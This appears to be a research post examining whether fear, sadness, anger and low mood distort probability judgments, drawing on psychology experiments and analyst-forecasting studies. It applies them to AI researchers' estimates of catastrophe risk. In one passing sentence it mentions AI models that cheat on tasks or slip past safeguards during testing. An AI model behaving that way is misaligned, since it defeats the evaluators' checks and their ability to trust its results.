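In six of the studies, the researchers randomly varied how much participants trusted their feelings. They asked some participants to describe two occasions when they had been right to trust their feelings, which most people can do, and asked others to describe ten. The second group struggled and tended to conclude that their feelings were less trustworthy than they had thought. In the *American Idol* study and one of the weather studies, the researchers asked people how much they trusted their feelings.

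| What participants predicted | How far ahead | High trust in feelings | Low trust in feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic presidential nominee, 2008 | 6 months | 71.9% correct | 63.9% correct |
| Box-office ranking of three films | 3–4 days | 47.5% | 24.4% |
| Winner of *American Idol*, 2009 | Up to 20 hours | 40.9% | 24.2% |
| Level of the Dow Jones index | 1 week | Off by 480 points | Off by 655 points |
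| College football champion (knowledgeable participants only) | 2–4 days | 56.9% | 46.8% |
| Local weather (52 people) | 2 days | 47.1% | 27.8% |
| Local weather (116 people) | 2 days | 35.5% | 17.1% |
| Local weather (175 people) | 2 days | 53.9% | 21.4% |

Three of the studies included a neutral group, whose members described past Google searches instead. Pham and colleagues pooled these studies and found that people with high trust in their feelings were right 53.2% of the time, compared with 31.9% for people with low trust and 34.4% for the neutral group. Trusting one's feelings seemed to help, while distrusting them did little harm. People with high trust were no more confident and took no longer to answer.

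The researchers considered two explanations. People who trust their feelings might be better at sensing what a crowd will do, but that can't explain their success at predicting the weather. The researchers preferred the explanation that a feeling summarises a lot of information a person has absorbed without noticing, while conscious reasoning picks out a few factors that may not matter much.

In the same studies, the effect disappeared among people who knew little about college football. Participants who trusted their feelings were better at predicting their local weather two days ahead, but no better at predicting it two weeks ahead (30.8% against 28.6%) or predicting the weather in Beijing or Melbourne. Trusting feelings seems to help only when a person knows the subject well and the outcome still depends on things she has had a chance to learn.

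The eight positive results are also weaker evidence for the effect than they appear. In the *American Idol* study, even the people who trusted their feelings picked between the two finalists less accurately than a coin toss would. Some of the significance tests also look too favourable. For the weather study with 52 people, Pham and colleagues reported a Z statistic of 2.51, where values above about 1.96 conventionally count as significant. An ordinary comparison of 47.1% with 27.8% in a sample that small gives less than 1.5. Their figure matches a calculation that treats the low-trust group's 27.8% as exactly known, although it came from a handful of people. For the Democratic nomination, they reported 1.84, while the ordinary comparison gives about 1.3. The results for films and for the largest weather study hold up better.

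No independent replication of Pham's studies seems to be on record. The open-science group FORRT lists replication attempts for 38 papers from the *Journal of Consumer Research*, which published the studies, but Pham's paper isn't among them. Of the 38, 24 failed to replicate, seven had mixed results and seven succeeded, though researchers may prefer to retest findings they already doubt. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) retested claims from 164 papers published in a range of journals between 2009 and 2018, and about half of the papers held up. A reader who knew nothing else about the emotional oracle effect might start by giving it even odds of holding up.

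Even if the effect is real, it comes from trusting feelings, not from fear. Pham and colleagues varied how far people relied on a sense that an outcome "feels right", and earlier work with the same technique had found no change in mood. A researcher who trusts her feelings might feel that extinction is unlikely. Relying on feelings also has a drawback, since *Should consumers trust their feelings as information?* reports that consumers who trust their feelings tend to follow them even when those feelings are irrelevant to the decision.

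### Why intuition needs feedback

Daniel Kahneman was known for studying the errors of intuition and Gary Klein for studying its successes. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The world must contain regular signs of what is coming, and the person must have had enough practice, with feedback, to learn them. They also agreed that a person's confidence in her intuition is a poor guide to whether it is right.

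Practice with bad feedback can be worse than no practice. The psychologist Robin Hogarth describes an early twentieth-century physician who was famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The physician felt patients' tongues without washing his hands between examinations. His predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease, and each success made him trust his intuition more.

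Participants in the emotional oracle studies had lived with their local weather for years and seen every day what it did. Nobody has watched several civilisations build advanced AI and seen which died out. A researcher's sense that extinction "feels right" may summarise a great deal of information, but she has had no outcomes from which to learn which parts of that information predict extinction. Her task is closer to forecasting the weather two weeks ahead than two days ahead, and people who trusted their feelings had no advantage in the two-week forecast.

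AI researchers do get feedback on smaller questions. Someone who tests models every week guesses which ones will cheat on a task or slip past a safeguard, and soon finds out whether she was right. If a new model alarms her, her alarm is decent evidence that something is wrong with it. Her fear that such a model would take over the world isn't based on comparable experience, though the two fears may feel the same to her. Some researchers say their fear began with a specific incident, and readers can then ask whether those researchers had learned to judge incidents of that kind.

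### How fear of AI can mislead

Mental pictures frighten people more readily than numbers do. Larsen's scenario, in which an AI tricks someone into releasing a deadly virus, has a villain, a victim and a moment of death. In another scenario, companies and governments hand over one decision after another to AI systems until people can no longer take those decisions back. The second scenario could be more likely and still frighten people less, because it has no particular moment to picture.

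If fear depends mainly on vividness, an expert is about as likely to fear a vivid scenario that could never happen as one that could. This is the case in the last row of the table of odds, where her fear should not change the reader's estimate at all. Vividness can also mislead her about which dangers matter. Each detail added to a story makes it easier to picture but less probable, since it is one more thing that has to happen.

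A researcher may also mistake anxiety that has another cause for fear of AI, as the theory of mood as information predicts. If her funding is running out, she could easily make this mistake, because she thinks about AI for most of the day and so is usually thinking about it when the anxiety comes. *Generalized Hangriness*, a LessWrong post by johnswentworth, starts with people who get angry because they are hungry and extends the idea to other emotions.

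Such mistakes make fear weaker evidence, but not worthless. In the earlier example, sound arguments frighten the expert 80% of the time and unsound ones 60%. Suppose that on half of the occasions when the arguments would have left her calm, an unrelated worry makes her anxious and she mistakes it for fear of AI. She then reports fear 90% of the time if the danger is real and 80% of the time if it isn't. A reader who starts with a 10% probability that the danger is real, and learns that she is afraid, should move to about 11% instead of 13%.

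## How far an induced mood moves a probability judgment

People can mistake a worry about money for fear of AI only if feelings carry over from one subject to another. Since the early 1980s, psychologists have tested this by putting people in a mood and then asking them about something else. The view that low mood raises estimates depends on the carryover being large enough to notice, while the view that fear is evidence depends on it being small, because unrelated moods make an expert's fear less informative. Most participants were students, and the researchers did not test AI forecasters.

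### One death and every other risk

*Affect and the Perception of Risk* (Tversky and Johnson, 1981) describes three experiments in which people read what looked like a newspaper story about one person's death. The researchers presented the task as a study of newspaper reporting. Later, in a seemingly unrelated questionnaire, participants estimated how often people die of various causes. The stories were graphic but gave almost no information about how common any cause of death was, so readers had no good reason to change their estimates. They felt much more depressed than a control group that hadn't read a story.

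A participant who reads about someone dying of leukaemia might raise only her estimate for leukaemia, or also those for similar diseases, such as lung and stomach cancer. If her mood is the cause, she should raise her estimates for every cause of death, including tornadoes and plane crashes. Tversky and Johnson designed the first two experiments to detect the narrower patterns, but found only the broad one. Participants who read about a death judged all causes of death about 40% more common than the control group did.

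In the third experiment, the questionnaire also covered misfortunes such as bankruptcy and divorce. One group read about a character who had a run of bad luck that involved no death or danger, and this story had almost the same effect as the stories about death.

Johnson and Tversky published the full work in 1983, reporting four experiments with 557 participants. A sad story raised participants' estimates as much for risks unrelated to the story as for related ones, and a happy story lowered estimates by a comparable amount.

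Because any one cause kills a small fraction of the population in a given year, a 40% increase adds about 0.34 to the log-odds. The same shift would raise an AI catastrophe estimate from 1% to 1.4%, or from 10% to about 13.5%. In log-odds, this shift is about a tenth of the gap between the lower and upper quartiles in the latest AI Impacts survey.

If a researcher's mood raised her probability for each of the five steps to extinction by 0.34 in log-odds, from 60% to about 68%, her final estimate would rise from 7.8% to about 14%. That would be a serious bias, but the calculation goes beyond the evidence. Johnson and Tversky's participants estimated how often familiar things happen, and nobody knows whether sadness moves a judgment about a step in an argument by the same amount.

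The result may also have a more mundane explanation. A student who doesn't know how many people die of stomach cancer has to guess, and perhaps sad people just write bigger numbers.

*Mood effects on subjective probability assessment* (Wright and Bower, 1992) found that happy people gave higher probabilities to good events and lower probabilities to bad ones, while sad people did the reverse. This makes it less likely that sadness merely leads people to write bigger numbers, since sad people would then have given higher probabilities to both kinds of event. The task is also closer to an AI catastrophe estimate than a count of deaths is. An updated version of the questionnaire asks for the chance, from 0 to 100%, of events such as a person winning a large sum in a lottery.

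### What happens when people doubt the feeling

Västfjäll, Peters and Slovic (2008), in *Affect, risk perception and future optimism after the tsunami disaster*, used a real event instead of an invented story. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami left more than 600 Swedes dead or missing, and the Swedish media were still covering it heavily the following spring. In their first study, half of 105 Swedish students wrote down the first three images that came to mind at the word "tsunami", and the other half did the same for "round".

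The students who thought about the tsunami felt sadder and more anxious, afraid and angry. They also saw their own futures as more limited, scoring 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.2 for the others. The scale covered opportunities and time left in life, so it measured pessimism rather than probability judgments.

The second study measured something closer to probability. It asked 125 people how likely 15 things were to happen to them, including a heart attack before the age of 50, gum problems and a doubling of their income. Everyone who had thought about the tsunami also had to list other major natural disasters from the past hundred years. Some were asked for two, which is easy, and others for six, which is hard.

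| Group | Satisfaction with life | Outlook (lower is more pessimistic) |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder of the tsunami | 4.86 | −0.19 |
| Tsunami, then two other disasters | 3.82 | −0.96 |
| Tsunami, then six other disasters | 3.95 | −0.22 |

People who listed two disasters became more pessimistic about their own lives. Those who struggled to list six were about as dissatisfied, but their estimates were almost the same as the control group's. Västfjäll and colleagues think the difficulty made them realise that disasters are rare and stop relying on their feelings about the tsunami. Mood-congruent recall doesn't explain this well, because someone who has just listed six disasters has more bad events in mind than someone who has listed two.

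If this explanation is right, a researcher could remain miserable and still keep her mood out of her estimate. Västfjäll and colleagues warn that she might have to repeat the correction for each new judgment, since the feeling doesn't go away. They also cite earlier work in which the effect of difficulty reversed when people had a strong reason to think carefully. So a researcher who takes extinction seriously and struggles to list six failed safeguards may give more weight to the number she listed than to how hard it was to list them.

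However, the effects in this study are probably too large to believe, although their direction is plausible. The paper's regression results imply that writing down three images separated the two groups' views of their future by about 1.8 standard deviations, which is close to the difference in height between men and women. Two of the paper's test statistics also seem to be swapped.

### Frightened people and angry people

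Västfjäll's participants felt several negative emotions at once. Lerner and Keltner (2000), in *Beyond valence*, argued that researchers should separate such emotions, because more than their unpleasantness carries over into later judgments. A frightened person feels uncertain and at the mercy of circumstances, while an angry person feels sure about what happened, blames someone else for it and thinks people can control events. If people bring these attitudes to a new question, fear should make risks look larger and anger should make them look smaller.

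Lerner and Keltner first found that people with fearful temperaments were pessimistic about future events, while those with angry temperaments were optimistic. People with different temperaments also differ in many other ways, so the researchers also induced the emotions in experiments for *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001). The pattern was the same, and angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of frightened people.

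The largest test took place two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Lerner, Roxana Gonzalez and two colleagues recruited a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88, and reported the results in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003). Some participants saw news coverage meant to frighten them, such as a report on bioterrorism, and others saw coverage meant to anger them, such as people celebrating the attacks. Fear raised estimates of risk and anger lowered them. Participants' existing emotions showed the same pattern. Angry people also supported tougher policies, according to ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003).

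Men gave less pessimistic estimates than women, and differences in emotion statistically accounted for 60% to 80% of that gap. This sort of analysis doesn't prove that emotion caused the gap.

The angry participants were closer to the truth, probably because anger lowered estimates that were far too high rather than because it helped them think. Participants put their chance of being hurt in a terrorist attack within a year at roughly 20%. Even a daily attack as large as that of 11 September would not have hurt that share of Americans. A cheerful bias likewise helped the forecaster in the industry where few projects failed.

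The fear in this experiment was also mostly integral, since people who were afraid of terrorism were judging terrorism. This may explain a contrast with Johnson and Tversky's sad readers, who thought everything was more dangerous. Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003), in *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center*, analysed judgments from what appears to be the same sample. Whether people were within 100 miles of the World Trade Center was related to their estimates of terrorism risks, but not to their estimates of routine risks such as other violent crime. Living near the target is a reason to expect more danger as well as a reason to be afraid, so the finding doesn't isolate emotion. It does show that people with a particular threat on their minds don't necessarily think everything is more dangerous.

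### Anger, sadness and anxiety

In *Beyond Valence in the Perception of Likelihood* (2000), David DeSteno and colleagues compared anger with sadness and found that each emotion mainly biased estimates of events that matched it. On this account, an angry person would overestimate how often car dealers cheat their customers but not how often children lose a parent, and the reverse would hold for a sad person. Two of the four studies also supported the mood-as-information theory over explanations based on memory.

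A researcher who is angry with AI companies could therefore err in either direction. If she is infuriated by the thought of extinction as something reckless executives do to everyone else, DeSteno's results suggest that anger would raise her estimate. If she thinks of it as another risk that people could control, Lerner and Keltner's results suggest that anger would lower it. Fischhoff drew a related lesson from his work on terrorism, warning that angry citizens "may exaggerate the probability of success in anti-terror programs" (Medical News Today, 2005). Someone furious with AI companies might likewise expect too much from a new law against them.

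Sadness and anxiety also affect people's choices differently. In *All Negative Moods Are Not Equal*, Raghunathan and Pham (1999) had students imagine one of three situations: a doctor urgently wanted to see them and might have bad news (anxious), their mother had died (sad), or they were having an ordinary day (neutral). The students then chose between a safer option and a riskier one with a larger reward.

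| Riskier option | Anxious students | Neutral students | Sad students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of $10, instead of 60% chance of $5 | 24% chose it | 38% | 45% |
| High pay with low job security, instead of average pay with high security | 32% | 56% | 78% |
| The same gamble, in a later experiment | 27% | (no group) | 59% |
| The same gamble, on behalf of someone else | 20% | (no group) | 29% |

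The difference between sad and anxious students was only a weak trend in the first gamble, but it was clear in the job choice and the later gamble. Raghunathan and Pham think that anxious people want to reduce uncertainty, while sad people want to replace something they have lost. When the students chose for someone else, the difference was no longer significant, but the experiment was too small to establish that mood matters less in such choices.

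The experimenters told these students the odds, so the results concern what people want rather than what they believe. If an anxious researcher turns down a job at an AI company, that doesn't show that she thinks extinction is likely. She may have the same estimate as a sad colleague who accepted the job.

### The weather study and other replications

In 1983, Schwarz and Clore published the best-known demonstration of mood as information. In telephone interviews, people reported more satisfaction with their lives on sunny days than on rainy ones. The difference disappeared when the interviewer drew their attention to the weather before asking, apparently because they realised why they felt as they did.

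Much larger studies have not found the weather effect. Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless (2013) matched the answers of more than a million Americans, collected over five years, to the weather where each person lived. They found no consistent link between weather and life satisfaction. Lucas and another group later ran nine tests in which they tried to change people's moods directly, and mood had at most a small effect on how satisfied people said they were.

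These failures don't refute Johnson and Tversky. People know their own lives well and may have settled answers to questions about them, but few have a settled answer about deaths from stomach cancer. Ordinary weather may also affect mood less than a graphic story does. The failures do weaken the claim that noticing the cause of a feeling removes its influence, since the weather study was the classic evidence for it. The tsunami study still supports a version of that claim, subject to the doubts already mentioned about its effect sizes. It may be sensible for a researcher to remind herself that she has had a bad week, but her mood could still affect her estimate.

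The findings on fear have held up better. A 2020 meta-analysis of 68 samples by Shannon Wake, Jolie Wormwood and Ajay Satpute found that more fearful people judged risks to be higher and took fewer of them. The average correlation was 0.22, which corresponds to about 5% of the differences between people, and results varied widely between studies. The analysis mixed experiments that induced fear with studies of people who were already anxious, and it mixed judgments of risk with decisions about whether to take risks. The average therefore can't be converted into a shift in log-odds.

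Johnson and Tversky's result has less support than its fame suggests. Most of the later studies described here changed the emotion or the question, so they are better evidence for the general idea that feelings move judgments of risk than for the 40% figure. Null results are also easy to miss. A student thesis, *The (lack of) Effects of Mood on Wishful Thinking*, tested whether happy people would be more inclined than sad people to predict the outcome they wanted, and didn't find the expected difference. One thesis is weak evidence, but many experiments that find no effect are never published beyond a thesis, so the published literature probably overstates the effect of mood.

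### How long the effect lasts

Moods induced in a laboratory fade within minutes, so they can't show whether a bad month has the same effect. Hogarth, Portell and colleagues (2009) studied ordinary moods in *Emotion and reason in everyday risk perception*. They sent 94 students in Barcelona, all with part-time jobs, three text messages a day at random times for ten working days. After each message, the students rated their mood from 1 to 10 and, from 0 to 100, the risk to their well-being from whatever they were doing.

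When a student's mood was one point below her own average, she rated the risk about three points higher. The average rating was about 26. Mood accounted for about 8% of the variation in a student's ratings. Among students who also judged how bad the worst outcome would be and how likely it was, those two judgments accounted for about 24%. Part of the link between mood and ratings may not be bias, because someone doing a dangerous job has good reason both to feel worse and to report more risk.

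Students who were gloomier than others on average did not rate risks higher. If the same is true of AI researchers, mood might explain why one of them says 10% on Monday and 12% on Friday, but not why her colleague always says 1%. Most of the disagreement in the field consists of lasting differences between people. However, the comparison between students is much less precise than the comparison between moments, because it rests on 94 averages instead of about 2,800 answers. Other evidence contradicts the finding, including 1998 research by Karen Gasper and Clore, which Västfjäll and colleagues cite as showing that chronic feelings affect judgments of risk much as passing ones do.

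Eduardo Andrade and Dan Ariely reported in 2009 that a decision people make during a passing emotion can influence their decisions after the emotion has gone. A researcher who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 15% in an interview on a bad day may repeat that figure for years, because it is now her published estimate and she would have to explain a change.

A researcher whose estimate has changed may not remember that she ever thought otherwise. *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2005) followed Americans' judgments of terrorism from late 2001 to late 2002. The judgments changed in line with people's experiences, but what people had since learned distorted their memory of their earlier judgments, an effect called hindsight bias. Reliving their earlier emotions didn't reduce the bias, according to Medical News Today. Fischhoff advised consulting historical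 records instead of memory. To check whether her estimate follows her mood, a researcher would need to have written both down at the time.

Individual moods should largely cancel out in a survey, since some respondents are presumably having a good day and others a bad one, but not if something has upset everyone at once. Swedes reported more negative feelings immediately after the tsunami than six months later, and a frightening AI incident could have a similar effect on people in the field. People surveyed that week might give higher estimates, though what the incident revealed could justify some of the increase.

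### From students to AI researchers

Students who estimated deaths from tornadoes had probably never considered the question before, and they had no earlier figure to fall back on. Many AI researchers have given a probability of catastrophe several times and can repeat it, so their current mood has less influence on the answer. A researcher who has never given one is closer to the students' position, and perhaps in a worse one. She knows more about AI than they knew about tornadoes, but nobody can look up the probability of an AI catastrophe the way they could look up the number of tornado deaths.

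The time people have to answer also matters. Participants in these experiments typically answered a page of questions soon after reading the story that upset them, and they had little reason to check their answers. Some AI researchers fill in surveys in much the same way, between meetings. Others spend weeks on a written forecast and show drafts to colleagues who are in a different mood, so a passing feeling should have less influence on the result. The experiments don't show how much less, because no participant had weeks to answer.

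The experimenters also chose moods that were easy to produce and had a clear beginning. Distress about AI often builds up over years, alongside the reading and work that inform the estimate. Unlike a student's reaction to a story about a stranger's death, a researcher's despair may affect what she reads for a long time, so she may end up with different evidence as well as a different mood.

Another problem is that the 0.34 is probably too high for everyday use. Johnson and Tversky compared people who had just read a graphic story with people who hadn't, and those groups probably differed more in mood than two researchers would on an ordinary working day. The figure could be too low for someone with severe depression, because no experimenter could ethically induce that mood.

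## What low mood does to professional forecasters

Students who estimate tornado deaths for a psychologist have had no practice and lose nothing if they are wrong, but financial analysts forecast for a living. An analyst at a brokerage firm predicts how much each company in a group will earn per share in the coming quarter or year. She publishes each forecast with a date, other analysts predict the same figure, and the company announces the true one within months. If expertise, practice and pay keep mood out of people's judgments, analysts should be among the people it affects least.

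The studies below concern company earnings and share prices, not AI. In most, the researchers inferred mood from the season, the weather or a nearby disaster instead of asking people how they felt.

### Gloomier forecasts in autumn

Seasonal affective disorder, or SAD, is a form of depression that returns each autumn and winter. Dolvin, Pyles and Wu (2009), in *Analysts Get SAD Too*, used the season as a stand-in for low mood and compared analysts' forecasts from the darker months with those from the rest of the year. Analysts usually forecast too high, but they were significantly less optimistic in the darker months, which made their forecasts more accurate. The drop in optimism was clearest among analysts in northern US states, where winter days are shortest.

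Comparing states helps rule out another explanation. Analysts often start with a high forecast for a company's financial year and lower it as the results approach, and many financial years end in December. That habit could lower autumn forecasts without any change in mood, but it should affect analysts in Florida and Minnesota equally, while short days should affect those in Minnesota more. But northern analysts may follow different kinds of companies, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of mood.

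Kin Lo of the University of British Columbia and his co-author similarly found that analysts revised their forecasts of the coming quarter's profits downwards more in autumn than in other seasons (UBC News, *The stock market gets SAD in winter too*, 2017). The pessimism reversed in spring and tended to return in the same analysts each year. A shared reporting calendar wouldn't explain why only some analysts become gloomy every autumn. Analysts' forecasts also varied less with the seasons than share returns did, which may mean that professional forecasters resist the effect better than the market as a whole.

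Unlike Dolvin's group, Lo and his co-author reported a cost to forecast quality, because autumn forecasts were less precise.

### Forecasts after a nearby attack

Antoniou, Kumar and Maligkris studied a much more sudden source of distress in *Terrorist Attacks, Analyst Sentiment, and Earnings Forecasts*. After a terrorist attack or mass shooting, forecasts by nearby analysts became more pessimistic relative to the consensus among analysts following the same company. The effect was stronger for analysts closer to the event and for those in regions with little crime, where the violence was presumably a greater shock.

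An attack can also harm local businesses, so an analyst who follows a nearby hotel chain has good reason to lower her forecast. That explanation fits another of their findings less well. Around the first and second anniversaries of an attack, the affected analysts again became relatively pessimistic, although the attack no longer provided new information about any company. This pattern also suggests that a single frightening event can influence professional judgments long after the first shock.

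If the consensus is too high, a frightened analyst who forecasts below it may be more accurate.

### How gloom can reduce error without adding insight

If a company goes on to earn $1.00 a share and low mood lowers every analyst's forecast by 3 cents, the effect on accuracy depends on whether the forecasts would otherwise have been too high or too low.

| Usual average forecast | Forecast in low mood | Usual error | Error in low mood |
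|---|---|---|---|
| $1.05 | $1.02 | 5 cents too high | 2 cents too high |
| $1.01 | $0.98 | 1 cent too high | 2 cents too low |
| $0.96 | $0.93 | 4 cents too low | 7 cents too low |

If forecasts are too high by b on average and low mood reduces them by g, the average error changes from b to b − g. The new error is smaller in size only if g is less than 2b. Low mood therefore improves optimists' forecasts unless it lowers them too far, and it always worsens the forecasts of people who were already pessimistic.

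None of the analysts in the table has learned anything about the company. Suppose one of them expects a retailer to earn $1.10 a share and an airline to earn $1.00, but the airline earns more. If she lowers both forecasts by 3 cents, she still has the two companies in the wrong order. A researcher could test whether sad analysts have more insight, as depressive realism would suggest, by checking whether they are better at telling strong companies from weak ones.

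Forecasts from Estimize, a website that collects earnings forecasts from both the public and professionals, fit this explanation. Jannati and colleagues found that when a larger share of the US population was depressed, the improvement in accuracy came mainly from optimistic forecasts, which are the ones a shift toward pessimism should correct.

The benefit may not last, because Dolvin and colleagues note that analysts' overestimation of earnings, though consistent, has been declining. If analysts' usual error shrinks from 5 cents to 1, as in the middle row of the table, the winter shift will make their forecasts less accurate.

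The same arithmetic could explain why practice doesn't remove the autumn pessimism. An analyst gets feedback every quarter, but if her gloom cancels part of her usual optimism, she makes smaller errors in autumn and the feedback gives her no reason to change.

Gloom should raise a group's estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe, which would make the estimate more accurate if the group underestimates the danger and less accurate if it overestimates it. Financial researchers can tell which way analysts lean by comparing many forecasts with the earnings companies report within months, but nobody has such a record for forecasts of extinction.

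### Late responses and scattered errors

Low mood can also harm accuracy by making people slower. Analysts need to update their forecasts when a company they follow announces its earnings. DeHaan, Madsen and Piotroski (2017), in *Do Weather-Induced Moods Affect Processing Earnings News*, compared analysts in different places responding to the same announcement. Those in unpleasant weather responded more slowly, or were less likely to respond at all, than those in pleasant weather. Because both groups received the same news, differences between companies can't explain the result.

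Crossing Wall Street's *The Impact of Bad Weather on Analysts* describes a study by deHaan and his co-authors that covered 5,456 analysts and 636,000 observations. Analysts in bad weather were 9% to 18% less likely than those in good weather to issue an annual earnings forecast, a target price or a recommendation to buy, hold or sell. In an early version of the study, deHaan and his co-authors also found that bad weather made analysts more pessimistic, and that storms and other physical disruption did not seem to be responsible.

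Professional investors may respond similarly. Institutional Investor's *Even the Most 'Sophisticated' Investors Have Rainy Days* describes a study by Danling Jiang, Dylan Norris and Lin Sun, in which share prices reacted more slowly to earnings news when institutional investors had unpleasant weather. George Mason University's *Even Smart Investors Get the Rainy Day Blues* (2021) suggests that professionals may not be much less susceptible to such biases than private investors. CFA Institute's *Weather-Induced Mood, Institutional Investors, and Stock Returns* (2015) summarises another study, which found that sunny skies encouraged professionals to buy shares and cloudy skies discouraged them. An investor who doesn't buy on a cloudy day may expect lower profits, or she may expect the usual profits but be less willing to take risks.

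It is less clear that mood causes these effects. The large study by Lucas and Lawless suggests that the weather may be a poor guide to an analyst's mood. A dark, wet morning might make her tired without making her sad.

Whatever the cause, a late response leaves an old forecast in place. Suppose an analyst has forecast $1.05, and bad news from the company should lead her to lower this to $0.95. Until she does, her published forecast is 10 cents too high. Here low mood keeps her forecast too optimistic, though it can also make her forecasts more pessimistic by making her gloomy. If the news had been good, the delay would have left her forecast too low.

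A researcher who is too dispirited to read new test results from AI companies could keep last year's estimate of the probability of catastrophe. If the results were alarming, her estimate would be lower than the evidence warrants. A reader who assumed that her mood had inflated it would lower it further, making it less accurate.

Jannati and colleagues found that the link between depression and accuracy was concentrated among people who took longer to issue their forecasts, and they attribute part of the improvement in accuracy to slower processing of information. People who wait may think more carefully, but they may also see more news before forecasting.

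Low mood could also make errors more scattered, which may reconcile Dolvin's result with Lo's. Statisticians split the average squared error of a set of forecasts into two parts:

average squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

Suppose that outside autumn, analysts' forecasts are 5 cents too high on average and their errors have a standard deviation of 6 cents. The average squared error is 25 + 36, or 61. If gloom in autumn reduces the average error to 2 cents and the standard deviation stays the same, the average squared error falls to 40. But if the standard deviation rises to 8 cents because analysts are tired or distracted, the average squared error is 4 + 64, or 68, and the forecasts are worse overall despite being less biased. Autumn forecasts could therefore be both less optimistic, as Dolvin's group found, and less precise, as Lo found.

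### Investors who recorded their feelings

None of these studies shows what individual analysts felt when they made their forecasts. *Being Emotional During Decision Making* (Seo and Barrett, 2007) measured feelings directly, but its participants were investment club members, not professional analysts. Their average age was about 25, and more than a third had a year or less of investment experience.

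Each of the 101 participants started with $10,000 of pretend money and could invest it in 12 real but anonymous stocks. Once a day for 20 business days, they saw the latest prices and their own results so far, rated how strongly they felt each of 22 emotions and other states, and then traded. They received between $100 and $1,000 in real money, depending on how well they did.

Seo and Barrett calculated three things for each person:

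- how strong their feelings were, whether pleasant or unpleasant;
- how closely the riskiness of their investments followed their feelings from day to day;
- how well they told negative feelings apart, based on whether their ratings of "sad", "angry" and "nervous" rose and fell together.

People with stronger feelings earned higher returns (correlation 0.23), as did people whose feelings had less influence on the risks they took (0.27). The two traits were almost unrelated, so a person could feel strongly and still keep those feelings out of her decisions.

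People who were better at telling their negative feelings apart let their feelings influence their risk-taking less, and Seo and Barrett concluded that this indirectly raised their returns. But these people did not earn more overall (the correlation with returns was −0.14, which was not statistically significant). They also tended to have weaker feelings, which may have cancelled some of the benefit. The study therefore gives more reason to blame letting feelings influence decisions than having strong feelings or failing to tell them apart.

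Even that conclusion is tentative. Participants saw their results just before they rated their feelings, so good returns could have caused strong feelings rather than the reverse. One participant also scored more than six standard deviations below the average for keeping feelings out of decisions. If that participant also had the lowest returns, that one participant's data could account for about two-thirds of the 0.27 correlation.

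The most useful finding for judging AI researchers may be that people responded differently to the same feelings. Some participants took more risks when they felt better and others took fewer, and the average effect was close to zero. Anyone comparing only group averages would have concluded that mood had no effect. If AI researchers vary as much, knowing that a researcher is unhappy would not tell us whether her mood raises or lowers her estimate.

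Feelings also weakened another bias in the simulation, much as gloom partly offset another influence on analysts' judgment. *Affect and the Framing Effect Within Individuals Over Time* (Seo, Goldfarb and Barrett, 2010) reports that participants generally took more risks after losses, a common pattern known as the framing effect. This tendency shrank or disappeared when they had pleasant or unpleasant feelings at the time.

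The participants' feelings were fairly mild, averaging 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4. Seo and Barrett suspect that extremely intense feelings could harm decisions by taking up short-term memory, so their results shouldn't reassure a researcher who is too frightened to concentrate.

### From company earnings to extinction

Analysts forecasting earnings estimate an amount and can start from what the company earned last year, while AI researchers estimating catastrophe risk assign a probability to something that has never happened. A shift of a few cents in an earnings forecast therefore can't be converted into percentage points of extinction risk. If mood has more influence when evidence is ambiguous, as the experiments on wishful thinking suggest, it could shift AI researchers' estimates more than analysts' forecasts.

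The studies of analysts also depend on low mood that comes and goes. Dolvin's group could compare winter with summer, and deHaan's could compare a wet city with a dry one. Some AI researchers have been distressed for years, and their mood may not change enough for such a comparison. If one of them has put the chance of catastrophe at 30% every year since she entered the field, her forecasts alone can't show what she would have said in a better mood.

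## Whether distress causes high estimates or high estimates cause distress

A distressed researcher who every year puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 30% may do so because of her distress. She may also be distressed because of her estimate, since most people would be upset to believe that everyone they love has a 30% chance of being killed. Experiments on induced mood show that feelings can change a probability judgment, but they don't show whether her distress or her estimate came first.

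No published study seems to have tracked both the moods and the catastrophe estimates of AI forecasters over time. Most of the evidence below comes from the general public, individual accounts, and research on COVID-19 and nuclear war.

### Four explanations of the same correlation

A survey might find that more distressed researchers give higher probabilities of extinction from AI by 2100. Distress may have raised their estimates, or the estimates may have caused the distress. A temperament such as neuroticism, or an event such as a serious AI incident, may also have caused both. All four explanations fit the survey equally well, but they imply different changes in a researcher's distress and estimates over time.

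| Explanation | What comes first | If her depression lifts | If an argument halves her estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress raises the estimate | Distress | Estimate falls | Mood stays the same |
| The estimate causes distress | Estimate | Estimate stays the same | Mood improves |
| Temperament causes both | Temperament, years earlier | Estimate stays the same | Mood stays the same, and she worries about something else |
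| An event causes both | The event | Estimate stays the same | Mood stays the same, unless the argument makes the event look less serious |

Recovery from depression is the clearest test of whether distress causes high estimates, because a person's estimate should fall when she recovers only if her distress had raised it. But she has to recover for a reason unrelated to AI, such as a new medicine. If she feels better because she has stopped believing in the danger, her estimate fell first. Therapy that makes her less prone to worry in general would also make the result harder to interpret, because it changes her temperament as well as her mood.

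Several explanations can be true of the same person. Low mood could raise her estimate, and the higher estimate could then lower her mood further. Let a be the rise in her estimate for each unit of distress, and b the rise in her distress for each unit of her estimate, with both measured in standard deviations. The loop then multiplies any initial blow to her mood by:

1 / (1 − ab)

The loop makes the effect of the initial shock only 10% larger if a and b are both 0.3, but almost three times as large if both are 0.8. Fear and estimates therefore drive each other up sharply only if both effects are strong.

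Temperament also has to affect both distress and the estimate strongly to produce much of a correlation between them. If neuroticism correlated 0.5 with distress and 0.2 with the estimate, and nothing else connected distress to the estimate, their correlation would be only 0.1.

### What personality surveys have measured

The best-known evidence on temperament is Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano's *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, which reports that more neurotic and lonelier Americans had less favourable views of AI's large-scale impact, while agreeable people and those at ease with technology had more favourable ones. They recruited 402 US adults online in June 2023 and had a randomly chosen group talk to a chatbot for at least ten minutes before the survey (Hedrih, 2026, *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*).

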